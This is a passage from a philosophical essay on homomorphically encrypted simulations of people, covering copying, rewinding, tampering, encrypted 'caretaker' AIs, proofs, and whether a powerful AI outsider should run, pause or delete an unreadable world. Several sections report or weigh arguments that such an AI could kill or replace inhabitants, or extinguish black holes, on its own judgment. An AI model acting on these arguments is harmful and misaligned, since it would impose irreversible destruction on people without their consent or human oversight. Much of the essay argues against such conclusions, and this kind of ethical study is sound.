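A stored copy protects against accidents, and nobody in it feels anything while it isn't running. Running the copy is more serious. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, a torturer could run the same torture on a second machine without adding any suffering. An outsider who runs a second copy of the encrypted simulation may therefore double any experience in it, without knowing whether that experience is good or bad.

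This complicates running every operation twice as a precaution, because the machine then does everything two machines would do. Bostrom argues that when a computer has unreliable parts or does some of its work in parallel, the number of identical experiences may be a fraction. Nobody knows how to count them here, but checksums avoid most of the problem because they test an operation without repeating it.

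In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) considers how digital people could protect themselves from whoever owns the hardware. He concludes that even with very strong cryptography, the owner of an ordinary computer could run many copies of someone, rewind them or kill them. He worries that an attacker might save a snapshot of someone and try a billion different inputs until they responded as the attacker wanted. Losing the key removes this danger, because the attacker couldn't read the responses. An outsider can still rewind John Smith to this morning and run the day again, and if he was tortured that day, rerunning it may make him suffer the torture again.

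Deletion is final once no copy of the ciphertexts remains. Destroying the evaluation key has nearly the same effect, even if every ciphertext survives, because nobody can make a new evaluation key without the secret key. John Smith would remain in the last state computed unless somebody broke the encryption.

### Searching for the key

The easiest approach is to look for a forgotten backup. Without one, the best known attacks would take about ten trillion years, but somebody may find a better one. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that is also based on lattices. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. HAWK depends on a different problem from learning with errors,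 so the attack doesn't help anyone decrypt John Smith. If a similar attack halved the bits of security of his encryption, decrypting him would take 2⁶⁴ steps, or about eighteen seconds at the same speed.

Announcements of such attacks are sometimes wrong. Green also describes a quantum algorithm by Yilei Chen that seemed to solve certain lattice problems efficiently and might have broken some homomorphic schemes. Chen soon reported a mistake in it that he didn't know how to fix.

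An outsider can pause the machine and wait for better methods, since a pause does the inhabitants little or no harm that they could notice. Waiting won't help if the machine has a sham public key, because then there is nothing to decrypt. And if somebody finds the key, the inhabitants permanently lose their privacy.

### Changing data you can't read

Changing ciphertexts at random is dangerous even in the toy scheme. The number 712 encrypts a 1 under the key 101 and has ten binary digits. Flipping the last digit gives 713, which decrypts to 0. Five of the ten possible single-digit flips change the hidden bit, and the other five change only the noise.

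In efficient schemes the damage spreads further. In the scheme that Mu and colleagues tested, one flipped bit typically changed all the thousands of numbers in the ciphertext by enormous amounts. Rajagede and Solihin report that one flip in an encrypted program for estimating house prices raised its typical error from tens of thousands of dollars to nearly a trillion. If the numbers in a ciphertext were the voltages of John Smith's neurons, thousands of them would take impossible values at once. It isn't clear which operations are most fragile. *On the Sensitivity to Errors in Homomorphic Computing* (Mazzanti, Chan and colleagues, 2026) singles out multiplication, whereas Rajagede and Solihin found that addition produced larger errors in the same scheme, because multiplication there includes a step that scales errors down.

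An outsider who knows what each ciphertext represents can make more precise changes. She could replace the encrypted temperature of John Smith's room with a fresh encryption of 20 degrees. She could also multiply the bit for a pain nerve by an encryption of 0, which would silence the nerve whether or not it was firing. But if his hand were on a hot simulated stove, he would then leave it there because the nerve would no longer signal pain.

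A conditional rule that stops only long pains is safer. Let x be 1 when the nerve is firing, and let y be 1 when it has been firing for more than an hour; both are otherwise 0. The rule replaces x with x × (1 − y) at every step. The machine can calculate this on ciphertexts, so the outsider can add the rule to the circuit, though she will never learn whether it has changed anything.

### A caretaker inside the encryption

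A commenter on Leake's post about the planet with the encrypted computation proposed that the superintelligence that finds the planet should encrypt a copy of itself under the same public key and build a larger circuit containing both the copy and the original simulation. The copy would be far more capable than a rule, and in Gentry's analogy of locked gloveboxes, it would be like a person inside the box.

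Let s be the state of the simulated world, k the state of the caretaker program, and f the original circuit. The new circuit F computes

F(s, k) = (f(g(s, k)), h(s, k)).

Here g makes any changes to the world that the caretaker has chosen, f advances the changed world by one time step, and h updates the caretaker, including its memory of what it has seen. The outsider runs F repeatedly on the encrypted s and k, as she ran f before. The caretaker can use the hidden values without breaking the encryption, like Gottesman's simulated Alice with her encrypted emails.

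A circuit has a fixed running time, so the caretaker can't take longer over a hard decision. But F can include a bit w that the caretaker controls, and use w·s + (1 − w)·f(s) as the next state. While w is 1, the world is paused and the caretaker can keep thinking. The caretaker could even pause the world forever, and the outsider would keep paying to run the simulation without knowing it was paused.

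The plan needs a way to put new data into the encryption. Leake accepted that the proposal would work if anyone who can run such a computation can also encrypt into it. Schemes differ in what they publish, and an evaluation key may not be enough to make fresh, secret encryptions. This is less of a problem because the caretaker's starting state needn't be secret. In the integer scheme, the plain number 1 is already a ciphertext for 1, with no multiple of the key and no noise added. Practical schemes likewise let a machine add plaintexts to ciphertexts and multiply ciphertexts by plaintexts. Anyone could then read the caretaker's program before it started, but not what it learned afterwards.

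Some builders could shut a caretaker out. In Christiano's design for a digital person's home, an obfuscated program holds the secret key. At each step it checks a signature on the encrypted state, decrypts the state, advances it, and encrypts and signs the result. It would reject a state if somebody had added a caretaker to it, because the altered state would have no valid signature. The commenter on Leake's post cited a proof that complete obfuscation is impossible, but Christiano needs only a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation. This ensures only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that do the same thing. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, calls its recent construction an amazing theoretical result.

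The caretaker also has to understand what it is looking at. The outsider can tell it which values represent pain if f is a published brain simulator, but not if f is a universal circuit, because then she doesn't know herself. Another commenter asked how you would insert an AI in the right format without a manual. Leake's answer was to put the whole world inside a program that the caretaker runs, so that it can study the world for as long as it likes before changing anything. It would then have to understand an unfamiliar program in plaintext, which is hard but not impossible. The outsider can send it textbooks and advice later, but it can't ask her for them.

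The inhabitants might be running encrypted simulations of their own, whose keys are also lost. The commenter suggested making the circuit large enough for the caretaker to encrypt another copy of itself at the next level down. Each level multiplies the running time, so with a slowdown of ten thousand per level, simulating one second at the second level would take about three years.

### Trusting a program that nobody can watch

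The outsider can test the caretaker first. She can generate her own keys, encrypt a practice world, run the caretaker in it and decrypt the result. If the practice world contains people, they are moral patients too. But practice worlds will contain only the problems she has thought of, and the real one may contain others. A caretaker that misclassified grief as a malfunction might suppress it for centuries, and she couldn't tell, because she would see only random-looking numbers.

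The outsider could save the world's state before the caretaker goes in, so she could in principle reverse the change. But she would never have evidence that she should, and if she did, the inhabitants would lose everything they had lived through since the save.

It is safer to limit what the caretaker can do. The outsider designs the circuit F, which is public, so she can choose how the caretaker connects to the world. If the only connection is the bit w, the caretaker can only stop and restart the world, however badly the caretaker goes wrong. The outsider could add another connection that lets the caretaker send messages to the inhabitants. These limits need no monitoring apart from the checks for hardware faults.

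A caretaker with humanlike thoughts may itself be a moral patient, and the outsider would be confining it for as long as the machine ran. The rule about long pains avoids this problem because it is clearly not a person, but it can't detect when somebody wants to be left alone.

The caretaker could read every thought in the simulated world, and the inhabitants haven't agreed to this. Christiano wants digital people to decide for themselves whether and how to hear from outsiders. A caretaker could respect this by asking them before it did anything else, and erasing itself if the answer was no. But it would have to read something first to find out whom to ask, and asking would reveal that their world was a simulation, which some of them might rather not know. They might also disagree about the answer.

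### Evidence from outside

An outsider may learn more from records about the machine than from the machine itself. A contract, a laboratory notebook or an invoice for a brain scan could show who built it and why, although such records may be false or incomplete. The strongest record would be the starting plaintext together with the random choices the builders made when they encrypted it. Anyone could then repeat the encryption and check that it gave the same ciphertexts. The plaintext alone isn't enough, because different random choices would give different ciphertexts. With the integer scheme, for example, the builders would have to say which encryptions of zero from the public list they added to each bit.

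An outsider with a confirmed starting state wouldn't need the key if nobody had fed the simulation secret inputs. She could run the same brain simulator in plaintext and see every state the encrypted machine had gone through. But that would mean simulating John Smith's life again, and if it was a life of torture, the second run might create another victim.

The visible circuit and the machine's memory and power use are weaker evidence. A published brain simulator suggests that its builders meant to simulate a brain, but they could have run it on an input of all zeros. Heavy power use suggests only that someone once wanted the result.

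### What the builders could have proved

The builders could also have published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "We know a plaintext and random choices that produce these ciphertexts, and the plaintext passes test T." The test can be any program that outputs yes or no. It might check that the state consists only of zeros, that it holds no more than one brain, or that it includes a consent form with John Smith's digital signature. The builders could likewise prove that they had made the public key honestly, which would rule out a sham key. They would need a *non-interactive* proof, a file that strangers can check later without contacting the builders.

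Once the key is gone, only someone who still has the starting plaintext and the random choices can make such a proof. The caretaker could write one inside the simulation, but it would be encrypted when it left.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also certify that a machine has computed correctly. Rajagede and Solihin mention zkOpenFHE, which adds these proofs to a common encryption library, and note that most methods for verifying encrypted computation slow it down by a factor of ten or more. An outsider can check a single step by repeating it. A proof would let her check a thirty-year run without repeating it, so the inhabitants would not risk living through those years again.

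To prove that activity in the pain nerves will stay below some level for the next ten years, the builders would normally have to simulate those years first, so somebody may already have lived them. They could avoid this by building a limit on the pain signal into the circuit, where anyone could see it. A proof about the starting state also doesn't cover what hardware faults or later visitors did to the simulation.

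No proof can establish that the builders destroyed every copy of the key, because a hidden copy needn't leave any trace in the published data. A proof can show that somebody is happy or conscious only if there is a program that tests for it. The builders would have to choose something measurable to test for, such as nerve signals or what the inhabitants say.

The builders could have left a lamp that lights up when somebody inside calls for help. Christiano suggests an obfuscated controller that verifies and decrypts the results of an encrypted computation, and a small one could operate the lamp without letting anyone extract the key. It would have to check that each ciphertext was the one for calls for help, since otherwise an outsider could use it to decrypt the whole simulation one bit at a time. Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows computation by a factor of something like ten billion,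 which is far too much for a brain but perhaps acceptable for a single bit.

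## What should an outsider do?

Leake asks in a post what a very powerful, well-meaning AI should do if it finds a planet covered in computers. The AI can tell that they are running something under homomorphic encryption, but it can't get the secret key. There may be a whole civilisation inside, and the AI can't find out whether its members are flourishing or being tortured. Leake agreed that sending in an encrypted caretaker would be a fine answer if it worked. The hard case is a computation that a caretaker can't enter or can't understand. The AI must then choose between letting the planet run, stopping it, and using the computers for something else.

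Leake would rather keep the inhabitants alive, but thinks killing them can be the least bad option when the only alternative is sufficiently terrible suffering. Some people who replied thought this too cautious, and others thought it monstrous.

### Replacing the inhabitants

One commenter saw no reason to preserve the planet. Encryption wastes so much computing power that the same hardware could support far more minds without it, and the AI could make sure those minds were happy. The commenter argued that the encrypted world is at best much worse than what the AI could replace it with, and at worst unimaginably dreadful.

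This argument doesn't depend on the missing key. Suppose the AI had the key and found a contented civilisation inside. If encryption makes the simulation run ten thousand times slower, the AI could still replace each inhabitant with ten thousand equally contented people, so by this argument it should still kill them. The same reasoning applies to any city of biological humans whose matter could run more minds in some other form. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to deny that the happiness of possible people can make up for killing actual ones.

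Leake does deny it. The inhabitants, if there are any, already have values, which may include staying alive. Leake cares more about satisfying those values than those of people who might exist instead, at least up to some reasonable factor of wasted computing, though how large a factor is reasonable remains open.

The AI could ease the conflict by slowing the simulation, which the inhabitants wouldn't notice. At one ten-thousandth of the speed, their world would need about one ten-thousandth of the planet's processors, though still all the memory that holds its state. The AI could use the other processors for new minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend a similar split between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with much stronger interests than ours. If only total welfare matters, giving 0.01 per cent of all resources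 to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, the same split might be over 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth.

An AI that isn't sure whether existing people have special claims can therefore respect those claims with little sacrifice. But the inhabitants lose something if there is a deadline, such as the death of the last star, because they will have lived fewer of their own years by then.

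### Leaving them alone

Another commenter took a position they called "cosmic libertarianism". They thought a civilisation would only encrypt itself as a defence, perhaps against visitors who exterminate worlds that contain too much pain. They argued that if civilisations have any rights, they have the right to go about their business. The commenter would allow intervention against a civilisation known to be causing enormous suffering for sadistic pleasure, but wanted everyone to recognise this as a declaration of war and to rule it out while there was any chance of negotiating.

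A third commenter suggested looking for signs of what the inhabitants want. If the planet has any defences, even weak ones, the commenter argued, the inhabitants probably want their world to continue, and an outsider should say hello and move on. The commenter also expected terrible worlds to be rare, because suffering is inefficient.

Leake agreed that they would be fairly rare, but pointed out that human societies have often produced huge amounts of suffering even when it was inefficient, because they were stuck in arrangements that nobody could change alone. A single all-powerful ruler could also make cruel values permanent. Leake gives self-determination great weight, but won't accept unlimited suffering for its sake. A society's decisions aren't the decisions of each person in it, and Leake thinks even someone deciding only for herself shouldn't be able to commit her future self to a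 thousand years of torture with no way out.

The planet's defences are weak evidence in the cases that matter most. They show what their builders wanted, and the man who tortured John Smith would have as much reason as anyone to build them.

It also matters who keeps the machine running. Leake's planet apparently needs no help from the AI, so the AI can leave it alone by doing nothing. But suppose the owner of a data centre finds John Smith's simulation in her basement. If he is in agony, she is paying for the electricity that keeps it going. The right to be left alone doesn't obviously include a right to her electricity, and stopping the machine doesn't kill him if she saves his state.

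### Does silence give the builders away?

The commenter who favoured replacement also argued that the missing key is itself evidence, because the builders could have kept some access open or published proofs of what was going on inside, but chose to do neither.

Suppose that visitors rate civilisations from 0 to 100, that the ratings are evenly spread, and that visitors are more likely to destroy a civilisation the lower they expect its rating to be. If every civilisation is silent, visitors expect each one to rate 50, the average. A civilisation that would rate 80 is then safer if it publishes a proof of its rating, and so is every other civilisation above 50. Once those have published, the average of the silent ones falls to 25, so the ones between 25 and 50 are safer publishing too, then the ones between 12.5 and 25, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*, and use it to explain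 why sellers volunteer facts about their products that buyers can check. In the end, only the civilisations with the lowest ratings have nothing to gain from publishing, so a visitor who meets a silent planet should expect its rating to be close to 0.

Leake objected that this assumes civilisations have roughly similar values, without which there is no agreed scale. One visitor might destroy worlds that farm animals, and another might destroy worlds that have given up religion. Builders who don't know which visitor will arrive first can't tell which proofs are safe to publish, and an ordinary civilisation may decide it is safest to publish nothing.

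Leake's other objection was that what happens to a civilisation needn't reflect what its members wanted. Leake thinks an AI that hardly anyone chose may well wipe out humanity, and a visitor who judged us by that result would be mistaken. This is a good reply to the idea that the inhabitants of a silent planet deserve to be destroyed, but a weaker one to the idea that they are probably suffering. If a dictator encrypted his subjects and threw away the key, you could infer nothing about their character from his silence. You may be able to infer something about how they are living, though, because torturers have more to hide than other people.

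Christiano offers a better reason to expect silence from good builders. He worries that someone could obtain a digital person's code and run huge numbers of copies in horrible conditions. He proposes sealing the person and a comfortable virtual home inside an obfuscated program, distributing that program, and destroying every unprotected copy. Inside, the person controls her surroundings and can pause herself for as long as she likes, or permanently. An outsider who found the program would see a computation whose key nobody could produce, and might be unable to tell it from one built for torture, even though its builder encrypted it to protect her from torturers.

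Rogaway (2015), writing after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance, argues that cryptography rearranges power by determining who can do what, and calls on cryptographers to develop better defences against mass surveillance. On this view, you would expect secrecy from anyone much weaker than whoever might be watching, and every civilisation is weak compared with a superintelligence that can take planets apart.

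The key may also be missing simply because it is far away. The forum post *Cryptographic life* assumes a galaxy of civilisations that exchange large amounts of data over hundreds of light years, and AIs that can move between computers. In that setting, travellers could send themselves as encrypted programs and rent time on foreign machines. They would leave their keys at home, hundreds of light years from the planet where a visitor found the programs.

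A believer in unravelling can correctly reply that even Christiano's sealed homes could display a zero-knowledge proof, since it reveals nothing private. But the builders would have to know the technique, expect visitors, guess what those visitors cared about, and make the proof before discarding the starting data. A few good civilisations that don't publish a proof are enough to undermine the inference that silent ones are terrible. Suppose nine in ten encrypted civilisations are good, the rest are terrible, and no terrible one publishes. If one in nine of the good ones also doesn't publish, half of the silent civilisations are good.

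| Share of good civilisations that stay silent | Chance that a silent one is good |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One in ten | 47% |
| One in four | 69% |
| Half | 82% |

Silence is always bad news in this example, since the chance starts at 90 per cent. How bad it is depends on how many good builders had no reason or opportunity to publish, and nobody has any idea what that number is.

### Black holes

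The commenter who defended cosmic libertarianism also raised an objection based on black holes. Suppose physicists agree that every black hole contains a baby universe, and that ours is inside a black hole in a larger one. We learn how to destroy black holes, but gain no matter or energy by doing so. Nobody can look inside, but many people have concluded that a typical universe contains far more pain than pleasure. By their reasoning, we should destroy every black hole we can reach, and the people in the larger universe, who can't see how we are doing either, should destroy ours. The commenter said that a morality like this leaves no room to live, because it condemns all life that can't prove it is worth living.

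Leake partly accepted the conclusion, writing that we should probably extinguish black holes if we have no other way to make sure that what happens inside them is acceptable. Leake added that "acceptable" would have to cover self-determination and other things besides pleasure and pain. Someone else replied that it was insane and dangerous not to have incredibly high standards when the subject was genocide.

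Most people reading this would object to being destroyed by well-meaning strangers, even though they can't prove that their universe contains more pleasure than pain. Their wish to go on living is evidence that their lives are worth continuing. This evidence is limited, because the people who take part in such debates are mostly comfortable, and the debates leave out animals and people who are being tortured. But it is still the best evidence there is, and an outsider who assumes that life is usually bad without considering whether the living agree is ignoring it.

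The objection also shows why a burden of proof can't settle the matter. A rule to destroy a simulation unless somebody proves it is good would condemn almost everything, including us. If the rule is instead to preserve it unless somebody proves it is terrible, any torturer who loses the key is protected. If the builders left no proofs, each rule treats every encrypted planet the same way, whatever is inside. An outsider who wants her decision to reflect the evidence she does have needs to use probabilities.

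### A worked example

Let p be the chance that the machine has inhabitants, and q the chance that their lives are good if it does. Count good lives as worth +100 and bad ones as −200, and an empty machine as worth nothing. Let C be the value of the best other use of the hardware. The expected value of running the simulation is

p × (100q − 200(1 − q)) = p(300q − 200),

and the outsider should run it if this is more than C.

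Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that digital computers can be conscious, a 90 per cent chance that encryption makes no difference if they can, and an 80 per cent chance that this machine is simulating somebody. Multiplying these gives a probability p of about 0.5 that the machine contains somebody conscious. Taylor's argument in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* concerns the second number. If Taylor is right that encrypted minds are conscious whenever ordinary digital ones are, then somebody who takes digital minds seriously can't set p at zero just because the data look random.

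With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, running the simulation is worth 0.5 × (210 − 200) = 5. If nobody has another use for the hardware, the outsider should let it run. If C is 20, she should not, because q would have to be above 0.8 to justify running it.

Running the machine does more good than harm on average if q is above two thirds, and more harm than good if q is below that. The probability that encrypted minds are conscious affects only the size of the stakes. To decide which way to act, an outsider has to estimate how the inhabitants are probably living, which she can't check without the key. In the table about silent civilisations, the chance that a silent one is good passes two thirds when about 22 per cent of the good ones stay silent.

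The size still matters when there are competing uses, since running the machine can never be worth more than 100p. The case for replacement is that C could be enormous. If the hardware that one encrypted person needs could run ten thousand happy people, and they all count in full, then C is a million, and no values of p and q would justify keeping the planet running.

### How the answer changes with your ethics

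Using +100 and −200 assumes that a bad life is twice as bad as a good life is good. The next table shows how other moral views change the advantage of running the machine over deleting it, with C still at zero, p at 0.5 and q at 0.7.

| View | Change to the sum | Run it if q is above | Advantage of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 67% | 5 |
| Suffering counts five times as much | Bad lives are worth −1,000 | 91% | −115 |
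| Only suffering counts | Good lives are worth 0 | Never | −30 |
| Killing is bad in itself | Deleting inhabitants costs 50 | 50% | 30 |
| Happy births add nothing, but miserable ones count | Good lives are worth 50 | 80% | −12.5 |

Leake leans towards suffering-focused views, and would more readily override a future self's wish to suffer than its wish not to be happy. In the extreme version of these views, only suffering counts, so there is no reason to run any world that might contain it. The black-hole objection is strongest against this version, because it implies that people in the larger universe should destroy ours even if the only suffering in it were a single toothache.

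The row about killing is a compromise with *rights-based* views. A strict defender of rights wouldn't weigh killing against any benefit, so she would say that the outsider may not delete people to put their hardware to better use, however large C is. For her, p matters more than q. Nobody may demolish a house that has a 50 per cent chance of containing a sleeper, though builders reasonably accept a chance of one in a billion. But a person can usually waive a right, and somebody in endless agony might well want to waive his right to life. The outsider can't ask John Smith whether he wants to. When relatives face this problem with an unconscious patient, they try to work out what the patient would have wanted, and if q were very low, a defender of rights could do the same for John Smith.

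The last row of the table comes from *person-affecting* views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On these views there is nothing good about creating happy people, because nobody is worse off if they never exist. This defeats the case for replacement, since most of C disappears. (Whatever the hardware could do for people who already exist still counts.)

But people in the simulation may have children too, and those children's happiness stops counting for the same reason. If half of the good in a good world belongs to people not yet born, only 50 of the 100 still counts. Many people who hold such views also think it is bad to create miserable people, so the −200 doesn't change. Although this view seemed to protect the encrypted planet, it therefore requires better odds than the original sum did.

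### When to pause

The outsider can pause the machine and keep its state without the inhabitants noticing any loss, and this gives her time. Let r be the chance that she eventually finds out how they are living, because somebody finds the key or the builders' records turn up. Let s be the cost of storing the state until then, and suppose the hardware isn't needed for anything else.

If she learns the truth, she runs the machine only if the lives are good, which is worth 100pq. If she never does, she can still run it or delete it on her original odds. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, pausing is worth

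35r + 5(1 − r) − s = 5 + 30r − s.

Running it straight away was worth 5, so pausing is better if 30r is more than s. With a one in ten chance of an answer, she should be willing to spend up to 3 on storage.

If q is only 0.5, running the machine is worth −25, so without the option of pausing she would delete it and get 0. Pausing is worth 25r − s. With the same odds of an answer as before, that beats deletion as long as storage costs less than 2.5. So pausing is the best option when there is a reasonable hope of learning more, storage is cheap and the delay does no harm. It is also the only option that frees the processors for another use without killing anyone.

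Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that developers of today's most advanced AI systems store enough information to reconstruct each system later, so that people in the future could revive it and give it a better existence. They suggest that about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running the systems might be a reasonable amount to spend. At that price, storage is worth paying for even when the chance of an answer is very small. But the price may be higher for John Smith, because an encrypted state takes up far more room than an ordinary one.

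If r is zero, the pause only postpones the choice. For its inhabitants, a machine that nobody will ever restart is no different from a deleted one, so the outsider shouldn't think she has avoided killing them. Waiting is also risky because the storage may decay, or somebody may obtain it who would run the machine without considering its inhabitants.

Christiano wanted digital people to decide for themselves when to pause. An outsider who pauses John Smith takes that decision away from him. If his life is good, he would presumably prefer to continue it, especially if he hopes to see his daughter again, so the outsider has a reason to set a date for reviewing the pause.

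### Rules for uncertain minds

Philosophers have proposed several ways to treat beings that may be moral patients. Most of these proposals were meant for animals and AI systems, which researchers can keep studying.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch calls something a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel, and is good enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. If the evidence isn't good enough for that, it may be an *investigation priority*, which means that more research is urgently needed. Birch wants precautions to be proportionate to the risks, and wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate.

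An encrypted simulation falls between his categories. If the circuit is a published brain simulator, there is a realistic possibility that somebody is in there, and the outsider can list the things that might be going wrong for that person. But she can't tell which of them are, and studying the ciphertexts further won't help her. She can only look for records outside the machine.

The idea of a precaution is also harder to apply here. If lobsters might feel pain, a cook can stun them before boiling them, which takes little effort and helps them if they are sentient. Neither running nor deleting an encrypted simulation is a comparable precaution, because running it risks torturing somebody and deleting it risks killing somebody. A panel could still recommend the few measures that would be good in almost any case, such as storing a backup, checking for hardware errors or refusing to run extra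 copies. It could also recommend a pause while somebody searches the archives. Birch's framework therefore works reasonably well for these smaller decisions, but it doesn't settle whether to run or delete the simulation.

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), argue that we should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they set the threshold at one in a thousand. The outsider can apply this rule without new evidence, because it uses the probability given the evidence she already has. John Smith's machine easily meets the threshold if p is 0.5. An unknown planet running a universal circuit may meet it too, since somebody put great effort into building it. But the rule only tells the outsider that the inhabitants count. To work out whether she should keep the machine on or turn it off for their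 sake, she also needs q.

Bostrom and Shulman, who put their propositions forward very tentatively, would give great weight to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. This raises the value of q that an outsider should insist on. They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, which favours pausing the simulation over deleting it.

But their plan for protecting digital minds depends mainly on inspection. They think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, because somebody could create, imprison and abuse them inside a private computer without anyone noticing. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that looks at everything, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories. They recognise that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Once the secret key is gone,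 an inspector could enter an encrypted simulation only as a caretaker does, and its report would come out encrypted.

### Do tiny probabilities take over?

If every possible mind counts, the outsider might feel obliged to spend her life guarding machines that almost certainly contain nobody. An encrypted planet could hold a trillion people, so even if she thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that they exist, the expected number of inhabitants is a thousand.

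The size of the planet-sized computer matters less when the outsider is choosing between uses for it. A computer a million times larger might hold a million times as many encrypted people, but it could also do a million times as much of anything else she wants. If p, the probability that the simulation contains moral patients, is one in a billion, running it is worth at most 100p, or one ten-millionth, on a scale where a computer certain to be full of good lives is worth 100. Any ordinary use of the same computer is worth more. If it has no other use, the tiny probability does decide the matter, but she gives up nothing by running the simulation.

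The number of ciphertexts also limits the number of people at stake, so nobody can raise the stakes just by claiming there are more. This differs from the usual thought experiments about tiny probabilities, in which a stranger can promise to create as many happy people as it takes to outweigh your doubts.

Neither point helps when the cost of acting doesn't grow with the size of the machine. An expedition to rescue a planet costs the same whether the planet has room for a thousand people or a trillion, so with enough room it will look worthwhile at almost any p. Suffering-focused views have a similar problem if they set no limit on how bad a life can be, because even a very small chance of a bad enough life will then outweigh everything else.

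A threshold like Sebo and Long's would stop this by letting the outsider ignore chances below one in a thousand, but it should apply to the policy of deleting encrypted machines rather than to each deletion separately. Suppose a company owns a thousand such machines, and each has an independent one in two thousand chance of containing somebody. If the company deletes them all because each is below the threshold, the chance that it kills somebody is about 39 per cent.

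The worry about tiny probabilities has little to do with John Smith. If someone finds a published brain simulator running on encrypted data, and an invoice for a brain scan in the next room, the probability that the simulation contains a moral patient isn't tiny.

### What the builders owe

The people who start an encrypted simulation are in a much better position than anyone who finds it later. They know what they are putting in, so they can estimate p and q far more accurately, and nobody dies if they decide not to go ahead. An outsider may have to accept poor odds because the alternative is killing somebody, but that does not excuse the builders for accepting poor odds when they start the simulation.

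Bostrom and Shulman say that creators of digital minds must consider the minds' welfare. They want such minds to spend nearly all their time above the point where life is neither good nor bad, and no time far below it. They also advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even ones that would be glad to exist, because somebody could design minds to approve of their own misery. This standard is demanding for people who plan to lose the key, because they won't be able to read the simulation and correct their mistakes, so they have to get everything right at the start.

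The obvious remedy is to keep the key, but whoever has it can also spy on the inhabitants, or decrypt one and run copies elsewhere. The builders could divide the key among several trustees, which makes abuse harder and, if the scheme doesn't need every share, also makes accidental loss less likely.

Christiano proposes a further protection for a person sealed in a virtual home. A small tamper-resistant device counts the inputs she has received. It signs each new message together with the current number, then increases the number by one. The program that contains her accepts only messages with the right signature and number. If an attacker rewinds her to message 500 to try a different wording, the device won't sign the new version because it has already signed a message with that number. He could still replay the original messages and make her live through the same events again, but he could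 no longer try a billion approaches until one worked.

If the builders intend to destroy the key, they should first publish proofs about the starting state, such as a proof that everyone in it agreed to be there. But Bostrom and Shulman point out that consent doesn't reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult, since someone may have engineered that consent. It also can't cover children born later, and if Leake is right about future selves, it can't bind even the volunteers forever.

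An exit would protect the inhabitants better. Christiano's digital people can pause themselves permanently, which requires neither the key nor outside help. The builders could design the circuit so that when an inhabitant sets a particular bit, the machine removes her from the shared world and stops updating her state. Because the circuit is public, every visitor could see that it includes this exit.

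An exit is also the best answer to Leake's point that visitors have different values. People who care about pleasure, preferences or rights could all think better of a world that anyone can leave. Other inhabitants must not be able to block the exit, so it should be built into the circuit rather than placed inside the simulated world, where someone could guard it. It still wouldn't help infants, animals, or people whose captors had altered them to never want to leave.

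Builders who can't arrange any of this could at least limit how long the simulation lasts. A chain of keys just long enough for eighty simulated years would keep a mistake from running any longer than that, but it would also end a happy world unless somebody had kept the last key and could use it to extend the chain.
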